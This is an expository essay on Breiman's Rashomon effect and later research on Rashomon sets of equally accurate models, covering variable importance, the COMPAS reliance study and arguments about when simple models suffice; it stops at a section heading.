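# Breiman's Rashomon effect and the study of Rashomon sets of models

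## What Breiman showed in 2001

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models with about the same lowest error on the same data. Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), named it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman was concerned about researchers who fit a model to their data and publish its answer about which variables matter. If many other models fit just as well and give different answers, the published answer depends partly on which model the researchers happened to find. Breiman quoted a 1989 textbook in which Peter McCullagh and John Nelder had already told statisticians to expect this. Later researchers kept the name and studied the whole collection of good models, the Rashomon set, instead of a single model.

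### Models and the two cultures

In this literature, a model is a rule that takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood test results, and returns a prediction, such as whether the patient will live or die. A model class is the set of models under consideration, such as all linear equations in five variables. A loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the outcomes. It is often the squared difference between prediction and outcome when the model predicts a quantity, and the share of wrong predictions when it predicts a category.

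Analysts fit a model on training data and then measure its loss on separate test data. They need the test data because a flexible model can nearly memorise its training cases and still predict new ones badly. When cases are few, they use cross-validation, in which they hold out a slice of the data, fit the model on the rest, repeat with other slices and average the errors.

Three kinds of model recur below. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the variables and converts it into a probability. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A random forest, Breiman's own method, combines the predictions of perhaps a hundred trees by vote. Each tree is built from a random resample of the data, and only a few randomly chosen variables are considered for each question.

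Breiman pictured nature as a black box in which variables go in and outcomes come out. Data modellers assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a weighted sum of the variables plus random noise. They then estimate the weights and read them as information about nature. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown, look for any function that predicts the outcome, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and counted himself in the other 2%. He had left academic probability for thirteen years of consulting, on problems like forecasting the next day's ozone levels in Los Angeles.

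Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model's mechanism. They apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well, and he thought few people checked. One of his examples was a study of whether a university paid women less. The investigators regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance and found the gender coefficient significant at the 5% level. Readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had asked whether a linear equation described salaries.

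The two cultures are less distinct than Breiman suggested. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, point out that "outcome equals some unknown function plus noise" is itself a data model, and that Breiman was really criticizing models with a rigid, simple formula. That seems right, but the Rashomon effect does not depend on how the cultures are divided, since Breiman found it in both regressions and neural networks.

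### Regressions, trees and networks

The regression case needs only some counting. Suppose that an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are 30!/(5! × 25!) = 142,506 ways to choose the five. The usual practice is to take the equation with the lowest squared error, but Breiman said that many others generally come within 1% of it, whether one measures the error on the training data or on a test set. He wrote out three such equations:

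- y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇
- y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂
- y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

Only x₈ appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. An analyst who happened on the top equation might write a paper about x₁₂, and a colleague with either of the others would have no reason to mention it. (Breiman offered these as "possible pictures" and named no data set, so they illustrate the problem and do not measure how common it is.)

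Breiman had seen the same thing with decision trees. When he removed a random 2 to 3% of the training data and regrew the tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

Training a neural network means starting from random weights and adjusting them step by step until no small change lowers the loss, a point called a minimum. Breiman trained one small network 100 times on the same simple data with three variables, changing only the starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

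Breiman linked this to what he called instability. When many models have close to the lowest error, a slight change in the data or in the fitting shifts the choice from one to another, and the new model can look nothing like the old one. The common practice of pruning variables makes this worse. Medical researchers often cut, say, 15 variables to four to get a simpler model, and Breiman warned that a small change in the data would very possibly leave them with a different four.

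Breiman's evidence for trees and networks is thin by present standards. He gives each a couple of sentences and no error figures, but later work supports his findings. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, recalls that he and 39 colleagues retrained large image, language and medical systems, usually changing only the random starting weights, and realised only afterwards that Breiman had run a small version of their experiment. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five data sets and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Varying the starting weights, as Breiman did, often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed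 more about individual cases. So a count like "32 minima" gives little idea of how much the models' predictions differ.

### Why tests of fit cannot choose

Breiman had two reasons to doubt that data modellers could weed out the wrong models by proper checking. First, goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether the data could plausibly have come from the model, give only a yes-or-no result, so they cannot rank two models that both pass. Second, nearly every model passes when there are more than a few variables. When he simulated seven-dimensional data with a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

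Residual analysis, which looks for patterns in the model's errors, is little better. Breiman reported that William Cleveland, one of its founders, had admitted at a Berkeley seminar that it could not uncover a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. The tests also no longer apply once an analyst has added or dropped variables after looking at the data. Two competent statisticians can therefore fit different models to the same data, find that both pass every check, and come to different conclusions about nature.

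Breiman preferred to measure predictive accuracy on held-out data, which gives a number that can be used to rank models. This measure rules out more bad models, but in his own demonstrations the rival regressions, trees and networks still had about the same test error.

Breiman suggested averaging models that are nearly tied in accuracy. In bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating"), the analyst draws many random resamples of the training data, fits a model to each, and averages the models' predictions or takes a vote. Breiman cited a study of toxic and nontoxic chemicals by Arena and colleagues, in which the usual procedure cut 15 variables to four. The bagged model was more stable than the single four-variable model and significantly more accurate on test data.

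Averaging the models helps anyone who wants predictions, but it does much less for someone who wants to know which four variables matter, since the average draws on many different sets of four. D'Amour compares it to averaging several contradictory causal models that all fit the data, which rarely gives the right answer. Breiman called averaging "one possible fix" and said the problem needed serious attention.

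### The hepatitis data

His most instructive example comes later in the paper, where he makes a different argument, that random forests give better information than logistic regression. The data cover 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Breiman estimated both methods' error rates over 100 runs, holding out a random 10% of the patients each time.

| Method | Variables used | Error |
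|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 | 14.3% |
| Random forest | 17 | 14.3% |

In the full logistic regression, variables 7 (loss of appetite) and 11 (spiders, which are spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin) had the largest weights relative to their uncertainty, the usual sign of importance. In the forest, scrambling the values of variable 12 (ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen) or 17 (albumin, a blood protein that the liver makes) raised the error most. The names come from the variable list in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Hepatitis* (1988), where each number is one higher because the list counts the outcome as variable 1.

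It is tempting to call this the Rashomon effect, with two methods and two stories. But the forest and the regression are not equally accurate. The gap between 12.3% and 17.4% comes to about eight patients in 155, and variables 7 and 11 by themselves do worse than predicting that everyone survives. Anyone who goes by accuracy can simply drop the regression's story. (The regression also did better with variable 12 alone than with all 19, so part of its trouble was probably the attempt to estimate 19 weights from so few patients.)

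The Rashomon pair is the forest that uses only variable 12, fluid in the abdomen, and the forest that uses only variable 17, a blood protein. Both predicted death with an error rate of 14.3%, so the error rates give no reason to prefer either. Using both variables together did no better.

Breiman thought variables 12 and 17 explained an older result. In 1983, Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had drawn 500 random resamples of these patients and selected the important variables afresh in each. An earlier analyst had picked four variables, including 12, but none of the four was selected in more than 60% of the resamples. Diaconis and Efron concluded that nobody should take the original selection too seriously. Breiman thought that 12 and 17 are so highly correlated that they substitute for each other, so whenever a model includes one it leaves out the other, and neither can be selected in a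 high share of the resamples.

Efron, in a comment printed with the paper, gave figures that complicate this. Either variable 12 or variable 17 appeared in 60% of the resamples, but variable 19 (histology, the study of tissue) appeared in 59%. Breiman's diagnosis probably still holds for 12 and 17, but his further claim that a single variable supplies virtually all the predictive power seems less certain.

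### Does the most accurate model settle it?

Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism, and he told Efron that the more accurate a model is, the more faith one can put in the variables it singles out. This is a sound reason to discard bad models, such as the hepatitis regression, but it does not resolve the problem of multiplicity.

The full forest is only two percentage points more accurate than each single-variable forest, a difference of about three patients. That is a reason to use the full forest for prediction, but weak support for a claim about the disease. The full forest also gives no basis for choosing between variables 12 and 17. Both come out as important in it, although a forest with either one alone does as well as a forest with both. The scrambling may even exaggerate their importance. Mentch and Hooker found that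 it tends to do this with correlated variables, because it creates combinations of values unlike any real case and then measures the forest's performance on them.

They also report, surprisingly, that adding variables of pure noise can sometimes make a random forest more accurate, so a variable may improve an algorithm's predictions even if it has nothing to do with the process being modeled. D'Amour reports that the problem grew as image and language systems improved, because the gains came from searching ever larger model classes, which turned out to contain many more ways of predicting well.

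How much the Rashomon effect matters depends on what one wants from a model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reads the effect as Breiman's argument against data modellers, who claim to describe how the data arose. On this reading, it does not apply to algorithmic modellers, who make no such claim. (Like the credit-scoring researcher Bruce Hoadley at the time, she disputes Breiman's other main claim, that accurate models generally have to be complicated.) Her reading fits someone who only wants forecasts, but it does not quite fit Breiman, who wrote that the goal was "accurate information" about how variables relate to outcomes. He used his forest to identify which variables were important in the hepatitis data, so the multiplicity problem applied to his work too.

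### Cox's objection

The statistician D. R. Cox, whose survival model was among those Breiman complained about, raised a different difficulty in his comment on the paper. Test data come from the same source as training data, but people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those the data came from. Cox asked how the epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would progress in Britain, and what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. He argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

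Breiman replied to this passage, "I agree." He granted that when data are too few to base predictions on and a policy decision cannot wait, it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He also accepted simple data models where the science already fixes the form of the equation. But he rejected data modelling as the only approach, and he complained that Cox had left algorithmic methods nothing more interesting than short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings.

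Breiman's concession was larger than he made it sound. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, sides with Cox and notes that cross-validation assumes the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter. He finds this assumption appropriate in many business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones.

The hepatitis example shows why the choice between equally accurate models matters. If a hospital began giving its patients albumin by infusion, variable 17 would rise at once, while the fluid that variable 12 records might not change. Two models that had performed equally well on the old patients would then disagree about the new ones, and the doctors could not use the old error rates to decide which to trust.

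### The Rashomon set

Breiman described the effect in words and left "about the same" error undefined. Later researchers turned it into a set. For a model class F, a loss L, a benchmark model and a tolerance ε of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(benchmark) + ε }

that is, every model in the class whose loss exceeds the benchmark's by no more than ε.

Researchers differ over the benchmark. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, fix it in advance, which keeps it independent of the sample and simplifies their theory. They suggest something like a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict injury severity. The truly best model in the class would be a natural choice, but nobody knows which one it is. Any other benchmark from the class has a loss at least as high, so its set includes every model in the best model's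 set, and perhaps more. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, instead use the model with the lowest loss on the training data. This needs no outside standard, but the benchmark then changes with the sample.

The hepatitis table shows how much these choices matter, though only loosely, since its figures are averages over many fitted models and the definition concerns single ones. If the benchmark is the full forest, with an error rate of 12.3%, no other model in the table is within one percentage point of it. At a tolerance of two points, the forest on variable 12 and the forest on variable 17 also qualify, and the Rashomon effect appears. At 5.1 points, so does the full logistic regression, whose important variables are 7 and 11. If the class is restricted to the logistic regressions in the table, with the best of them as the benchmark, a tolerance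 of two points admits the regression on variable 12 alone and the full regression, but not the regression on variable 17 alone.

There is no rule for choosing the tolerance ε. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) cautions that a very small ε may leave only near-copies of the best model. In one of its experiments, the average test accuracy of the models in the set rose until ε reached 0.016 and then fell. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) requires models to be similar on several performance measures, each with its own threshold, rather than on a single loss. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that researchers typically tailor the definition to the purpose of the study. The set therefore depends on the class, the loss, the benchmark and ε, and a claim that all good models agree about a variable holds only for those choices.

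## How much good models rely on a variable

In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the credit-scoring researcher Bruce Hoadley doubted that anyone could measure a variable's importance. He based this on what he called a "Ping-Pong theorem". If his team told Breiman how accurate their best model was, Breiman could build a better one, and if Breiman told them about his, they could beat it in turn. Similarly, he thought, if x₁ is important in one accurate model, somebody can find other inputs and another algorithm that do just as well without it. x₁ is then unimportant in the second model.

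The "theorem" was a generalisation from experience. On one credit data set, every model that Hoadley fitted with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample, so some of the 36 could be dropped. But a variable that carries information found nowhere else cannot be replaced, and Hoadley gave no way to identify such variables.

Bradley Efron asked, more basically, in what sense variables 12, 17 and 19 in the hepatitis data were "important" or "not important". Breiman replied that this had puzzled him on and off for quite a while. Statisticians had always defined importance by some procedure, such as deleting the variable and measuring how much accuracy falls. But if two variables are highly correlated, deleting either one doesn't reduce accuracy, while deleting both may reduce it a lot. Breiman's own scrambling method picks out both, but he admitted that importance "does not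 yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition".

### From one model to all good models

Fisher and colleagues first measure how much a single model relies on a variable, then find the lowest and highest values of that measure across the Rashomon set.

A model's reliance on a variable is its loss after the analyst scrambles that variable, divided by its ordinary loss. To scramble a variable, the analyst takes its value from one random case and everything else, including the outcome, from another. The variable keeps its usual spread of values but no longer carries any information about the outcome. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling leaves the loss unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The same definition works for a group of variables scrambled together.

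(Reliance can fall below 1, for instance if a model treats a variable as raising the outcome when it really lowers it. In many cases there is then another model, at least as accurate, with a reliance of exactly 1.)

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If the minimum is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the variable, and analysts should treat it carefully. If the maximum is low, no good model relies on it much, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the range runs from 1 to a high value, the variable is useful but replaceable. In these terms, Hoadley predicted that the minimum is 1 for every variable if the class is broad enough.

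### Two identical variables

For example, suppose that X₁ and X₂ are always equal and have variance 1, and that Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. If a linear model predicts Y as b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ with b₁ + b₂ = 1, its prediction equals X₁. Its only error is then the noise, so its squared-error loss is 1, the lowest any model can achieve.

Now replace X₁ with X₁′, the value from another random case. The error becomes

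Y − b₁X₁′ − b₂X₂ = b₁(X₁ − X₁′) + noise.

The difference between two independent values of X₁ has variance 2, so the loss is now 1 + 2b₁². Because the ordinary loss is 1, the model's reliance on X₁ is also 1 + 2b₁². By the same argument, its reliance on X₂ is 1 + 2b₂².

| b₁ | b₂ | Loss | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
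| 10 | −9 | 1 | 201 | 163 |

If the class allows only non-negative coefficients, the range for X₁ is 1 to 3, even at a tolerance of zero. If it allows any coefficients, the range has no upper limit. Analysts often cap the sum of the squared coefficients to stop a model from fitting noise. A cap of 1 also gives a range of 1 to 3, and a cap of 5 gives 1 to 9. So the top of the range can depend almost entirely on a setting the analyst chose for other reasons.

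The four models in the table also make identical predictions for every case that can occur. They differ only when X₁ and X₂ are unequal, which happens only when someone scrambles one of the variables. This is an extreme case of the problem Mentch and Hooker raise about scrambling.

Fisher and colleagues also define conditional model reliance, in which the analyst scrambles X₁ only among cases with the same value of X₂. They illustrate it with age and wealth as predictors of promotion, where one might want to know what wealth adds once age is known. In the earlier example, this scrambling changes nothing, so the conditional reliance is 1 for both variables. This is correct, since neither adds anything to the other, but someone who therefore dropped both would double the loss from 1 to 2. Breiman had the same problem with deletion. Conditional reliance is also harder to estimate, because few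 cases match exactly when the other variables are numerous or continuous.

### Finding the ends of the range

A class of linear models has infinitely many members, so nobody can check them one by one. Fisher and colleagues instead represent each model as a point on a graph, with its ordinary loss on the horizontal axis and its scrambled loss on the vertical axis. The model's reliance on the variable is the slope of the line from the origin to that point.

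To bound the lowest slope, they choose a weight γ and find the model that minimises γ × (ordinary loss) + (scrambled loss). The minimum defines a line that no model's point can lie below. Together with the limit on ordinary loss, this line gives a lower bound on the slope for every good model. They use binary search to find the γ that gives the tightest bound. A similar search gives an upper bound on the highest slope.

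The method depends on finding a true minimum each time. With linear models and squared error, the weighted sum is a quadratic function of the coefficients, and standard methods can minimise it exactly, even with a cap on the coefficients. The same holds for kernel models, which compare a new case with a list of reference cases and add up the weighted similarities. Their predictions are still linear in the weights, even though they can fit curves and interactions between variables.

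Neural networks lack this property. Finding a network's lowest possible training loss is an open problem, so Fisher and colleagues left the range for networks open as well. A trial-and-error search can still give a partial answer, because each good network it finds proves that the range extends at least to that network's reliance on the variable. The search can show that good networks differ widely in their reliance, but not that they all rely on the variable about equally.

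A range computed from a sample may not hold for the population. Fisher and colleagues prove two kinds of bound to address this. If the analyst computes the sample range at a somewhat larger tolerance, the outer bound guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the true range extends beyond the sample range by no more than an error term. The inner bound guards against a sample range that is too wide because the extreme models overfit, and it requires a limit on the complexity of the model class. The corrections in both bounds shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

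The extra tolerance shrinks slowly as the number of cases grows. For the outer bound, it is 2B√(ln(3/δ)/2n), where n is the number of cases, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and B is the most that a model's loss on one case can differ from the benchmark's. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, B is 1. With δ at 5% and 155 cases, as in the hepatitis data, the extra tolerance is 23 percentage points, and a rule that predicts survival for everyone would count as a good model. With 2,873 cases, it is still about 5 points. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting intervals impractically large. They use the theory only to justify the sample range as an estimate, and measure its uncertainty by recomputing it on random resamples of the data (the bootstrap).

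### The COMPAS study

Their main application was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. COMPAS was known not to use race explicitly, but critics worried that it used race indirectly, through variables correlated with it.

Fisher and colleagues studied the 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian in a public data set from Broward County, Florida. They fitted kernel models to predict each defendant's COMPAS violent recidivism score, not whether the person reoffended. They used 500 defendants to set up the model class and the benchmark, and the other 2,873 to compute the ranges. The tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated squared error. They grouped race with sex, and grouped age with the number of prior offences and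 whether the current charge was a felony.

| | Race and sex | Age, priors, felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the benchmark model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range over the good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex therefore raises a good model's loss by at most 56%, while scrambling the other three variables raises it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex have at most a modest influence on the score, and perhaps none. The other three variables are also a counterexample to Hoadley's claim, at least within this class of models, because every good model relies on them as a group.

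The two ranges do not overlap, but the bootstrap intervals do, between 1.62 and 1.73, so the ranking of the two groups is a little less certain than the ranges suggest. Because the models' weights are capped, 3.61 is also the highest reliance any model in the class can have, good or bad, and COMPAS might rely on age and priors more than that.

The results so far describe kernel models that imitate COMPAS. To extend them to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies for them that are missing from the data set. They make the same assumption for the other group of variables. This is weaker than assuming that COMPAS is a kernel model, but nobody can check it directly without the COMPAS formula.

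Their simulations give some idea of when an assumption like this fails. They generated data from a curved function, computed the range with linear models only, and checked how often the bootstrap interval contained the true function's reliance. The intervals remained reliable up to moderate curvature, where a standard method based on single fitted models was already becoming unreliable. With stronger curvature both methods failed, mostly because no good linear model relied on the variables as much as the true function did. Larger samples generally made the errors worse, since the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The COMPAS study is probably less vulnerable to this problem because kernel models are far more flexible than linear models, though the simulations do not establish that.

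COMPAS's own reliance is also hard to define, because COMPAS predicts its own score perfectly, so its ordinary loss is zero and the ratio is undefined. The assumption makes more sense if "COMPAS" means the average score that the tool gives to people with the same age, priors, charge, race and sex. Race then counts only as far as it helps to predict the score once the other facts are known. If COMPAS made heavy use of an unrecorded questionnaire answer that was only loosely related to race, the study would correctly find a small role for race.

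The grouping of variables is a more serious limit. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences. Any influence of race through the number of priors therefore counts towards the second group in their table. The result is evidence only that race and sex add little to a prediction of the score from age, priors and charge. It leaves open whether COMPAS scores Black and white defendants alike and whether using priors in this way is fair.

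### Reliance and the world

Breiman wanted to know which variables matter in nature, but model reliance describes a model. Fisher and colleagues connect the two when the variable is a yes-or-no treatment. They consider the function that gives the true average outcome for each combination of treatment and background variables, and assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. How much this function relies on the treatment then depends on how large the treatment's effects are, how much they vary between people, how much noise remains, and how common the treatment is.

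Because of the last item, a low reliance, even in a perfect model, may only mean that the variable hardly varied in the data. Suppose that a drug raises everyone's outcome by 2 units and the remaining noise has variance 1. The drug works equally well however many patients take it, but the true function's reliance on it is 3 if half of them do and 1.72 if a tenth do. If they all take it, the reliance is 1, because scrambling a column of identical values changes nothing.

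Rudin, a co-author of the COMPAS study, has since recommended that people who want to understand how data arose should use methods for variable importance and causal inference that do not depend on any single model.

### Resampling the data

Model class reliance gives only the two ends of a range. A single unusual model can set either end, and slight changes in the data can move them. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems. As *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains, the method draws many bootstrap resamples of the data, finds the Rashomon set for each, and computes the variable's importance across the models in each set. The method produces a distribution of importance values and works with almost any measure of importance.

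Donnelly and colleagues report that their method distinguished important variables from irrelevant ones, and estimated a variable's true importance in the process that generated the data more accurately than earlier methods did. They also applied it to predicting HIV load. The main restriction is that the analyst must be able to compute the Rashomon set, which in 2023 was possible for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models (which include logistic regression).

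Resampling accounts for chance variation in a sample, but it cannot separate variables that always vary together. In the earlier example, X₁ and X₂ are identical in every resample, so the range of reliance on X₁ stays at 1 to 3. A distribution over that range also depends on how the models are weighted, which the data don't determine. If the good models are weighted uniformly over the coefficient b₁, from 0 to 1, about 29% of them have a reliance on X₁ above 2. If they are weighted uniformly over reliance, 50% do.

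### Several kinds of model at once

The studies above mostly stay within one model class at a time, usually to keep the computation manageable. The definition doesn't require this, and Fisher and colleagues note that a class may combine, say, all linear models with all small decision trees. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) provides a practical way to search such mixtures. CASH stands for "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization", which means choosing the type of model and its settings together. The paper's algorithm fits some of the candidates, predicts the losses of the rest, and then fits whichever candidate would help most in deciding which ones belong in the set.

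They searched up to six types of model on nine data sets: two kinds of decision tree, boosted trees (which add up many small trees), neural networks, support vector machines and penalised linear models. They counted a model as good if its loss was within 5% of the loss of the best model of any type. They compared the results with the Rashomon set from TreeFARMS, a program that finds the good models among sparse decision trees.

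One data set was a version of the COMPAS data with yes-or-no variables, used to predict reoffending, not the COMPAS score. All six types of model appeared in the mixed set, including 178 boosted-tree models and 66 neural networks. Ewald and colleagues scaled the importance values so that each model's most important variable scored 1. For one variable about prior offences, most of the sparse trees gave a value near 0 or near 1, while many models in the mixed set fell between 0.25 and 0.6. This is probably because a small tree has room for only a few questions, so it either gives a variable a leading place or leaves it out. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions about the variable's importance depending on which set they examined.

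The importance of variables differed between types of model on all the data sets, though by different amounts. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, no sparse tree performed close enough to the best model to enter the mixed set. The trees in the TreeFARMS sets for these data differed in how much they relied on each variable, but they were good only compared with other trees, and an analyst choosing from more types of model would have rejected them.

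Adding model types can widen or narrow the range. If the benchmark and the tolerance stay fixed, the range can't narrow, because every model that was good before is still good. If the benchmark is the best model found, a new type of model may set a higher benchmark, and some models that were good before may no longer qualify. The COMPAS study fixed its benchmark in advance, so adding other model types to its kernel class could not have narrowed its ranges, and might have raised the 1.56 for race and sex.

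The mixed sets also leave out some good models, because Ewald and colleagues fit one model for each choice of settings and so include only models that the usual fitting procedures produce. In the example with identical variables, a standard procedure would hardly ever return b₁ = 10 and b₂ = −9, although that model is as accurate as any other. Their results are good evidence that a variable's importance differs between types of model, but even where its importance is similar across a set, it may differ in a good model that nobody fitted.

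## When many good models make a simple one likely

Having many good models makes it harder for analysts to tell which variables matter, but it may help people who want a model they can read, because one of thousands of equally accurate models may be simple.

Breiman thought that simplicity and accuracy usually conflict. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are better. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

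### Hoadley's scorecard

Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, disagreed, based on his experience. A scorecard divides each characteristic of a borrower, such as the number of late payments, into ranges, assigns points to each range and adds up the borrower's points. On the data set where his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all did equally well, Hoadley kept the smallest, which had 162 weights. He was sure it was missing interactions between characteristics, so he tried adding adjustments for particular groups of borrowers, but none improved its results on the test sample. The model also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built from the same data.

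Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. He described a money management company that chose stocks with large neural networks and kept its clients happy by showing them decision trees fitted to the networks' outputs. In stock prediction and credit rating, he wrote, interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed".

Hoadley had only one data set, and he did not claim that the result would hold for others. The result also only partly supports simplicity. His scorecard was a simple kind of model and matched the neural network, but a typical scorecard had about 15 characteristics and his, which he nicknamed the Fat Scorecard, had more. It was more accurate than a thinner scorecard on the original test sample and on three more from one, two and three years later.

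### What counts as simple

Rudin argues that Hoadley's experience is the norm for tables of data with noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if two cases with identical recorded facts can turn out differently, as two borrowers with the same history can. Image recognition is different because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. From 2007, her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power engineers could understand and use to help the team find faults in the data.

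Part of the dispute is about the word "simple". Rudin calls any model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes small decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. A scorecard is a generalised additive model whose curves are step functions. She thinks Breiman had in mind only linear models and the trees produced by CART, the program that he and three colleagues published in 1984.

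CART builds a tree one question at a time, choosing each for its immediate benefit, so it can miss a good tree. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two valves is open, and all four combinations of open and closed are equally common. Neither valve predicts failure by itself, so CART finds no benefit in splitting on either, but a tree that tests both is always right. Newer programs search over whole trees, and Rudin reports that they find small, accurate ones within seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

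Breiman's own comparison of random forests with single CART trees fits her distinction fairly well. These are some of his test error rates:

| Data set | Forest | Single CART tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |

The forest has a large advantage on letters and digits, where a person can usually tell the right answer, and almost none on diabetes. The glass data are a possible exception, with a high error rate and a large gap, but they cover only 214 samples in six categories. The errors may come more from a shortage of cases than from noise, and a better tree than CART's may exist.

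### The Rashomon ratio

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives a mathematical argument for why simple models so often do well. The paper is the published version of their 2019 paper on Rashomon curves. It defines the Rashomon ratio as the share of a model class that lies in the Rashomon set. For a finite class, this is the number of good models divided by the total number of models. For a continuous class, such as linear equations, it is a ratio of volumes.

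If 1% of the models in a class are good and an analyst draws 500 at random, the probability that at least one is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A theorem in the paper applies the same reasoning to simple models. If 100,000 simple models are a random sample of the complex class, a Rashomon ratio of 0.0053% is enough for a 99% chance that the best simple model performs about as well as the best complex one. With 10,000 cases, "about as well" means that the simple model's training error is between 3.0 percentage points below the complex model's true error and 1.6 points plus the tolerance above it.

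But simple models are not random draws. If an outcome depends on a subtle combination of 20 variables, every five-leaf tree may predict it badly, even if many large trees predict it well. Semenova and colleagues call the random-draw example artificial and later replace it with a different premise.

### From a large set to a simple model

The new premise is that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. For example, each model might have a single coefficient, b, between 0 and 10. The complex class allows any value of b, and the simple class allows only whole numbers. Every value is within 0.5 of a whole number, so the premise holds.

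Suppose the good models are those with b between 3.2 and 6.9. Three separate stretches of width 1 fit into this range, for example 3.2 to 4.2, 4.25 to 5.25 and 5.3 to 6.3. Each stretch must contain the whole number nearest its centre, so there are at least three good simple models, and here they are 4, 5 and 6. If the good models only run from 3.2 to 3.9, no stretch of width 1 fits, so the argument doesn't guarantee a good simple model, and here there is none.

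In general, each model is a point in a many-dimensional space, and the stretches become balls of radius δ, the greatest possible distance between a good complex model and the simple model nearest to it. The Rashomon set contains at least as many good simple models as the number of separate balls that fit inside it, and a larger set has room for more balls. Because the simple class is small, the training loss of these models is also a fairly reliable guide to their loss on new cases.

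The theorem also requires a smooth loss, meaning that if two models are within δ of each other, their losses differ by at most Kδ for some constant K. If a model's loss is at least Kδ below the limit, then every model within δ of it is also good. The share of wrong predictions is not smooth in this sense, because a tiny change in a predicted probability can flip a prediction from "repay" to "default".

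The argument relies mainly on the premise about nearby simple models, and whether that premise holds depends on what counts as simple. Semenova and colleagues note that decision trees can approximate smooth functions but may have to be enormous to do so. If ten variables each lie between 0 and 1, a tree that stays within 0.1 of their average everywhere needs at least 5¹⁰ leaves, or about 9.8 million. A linear equation with ten equal weights computes the average exactly.

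### Ratios in real data

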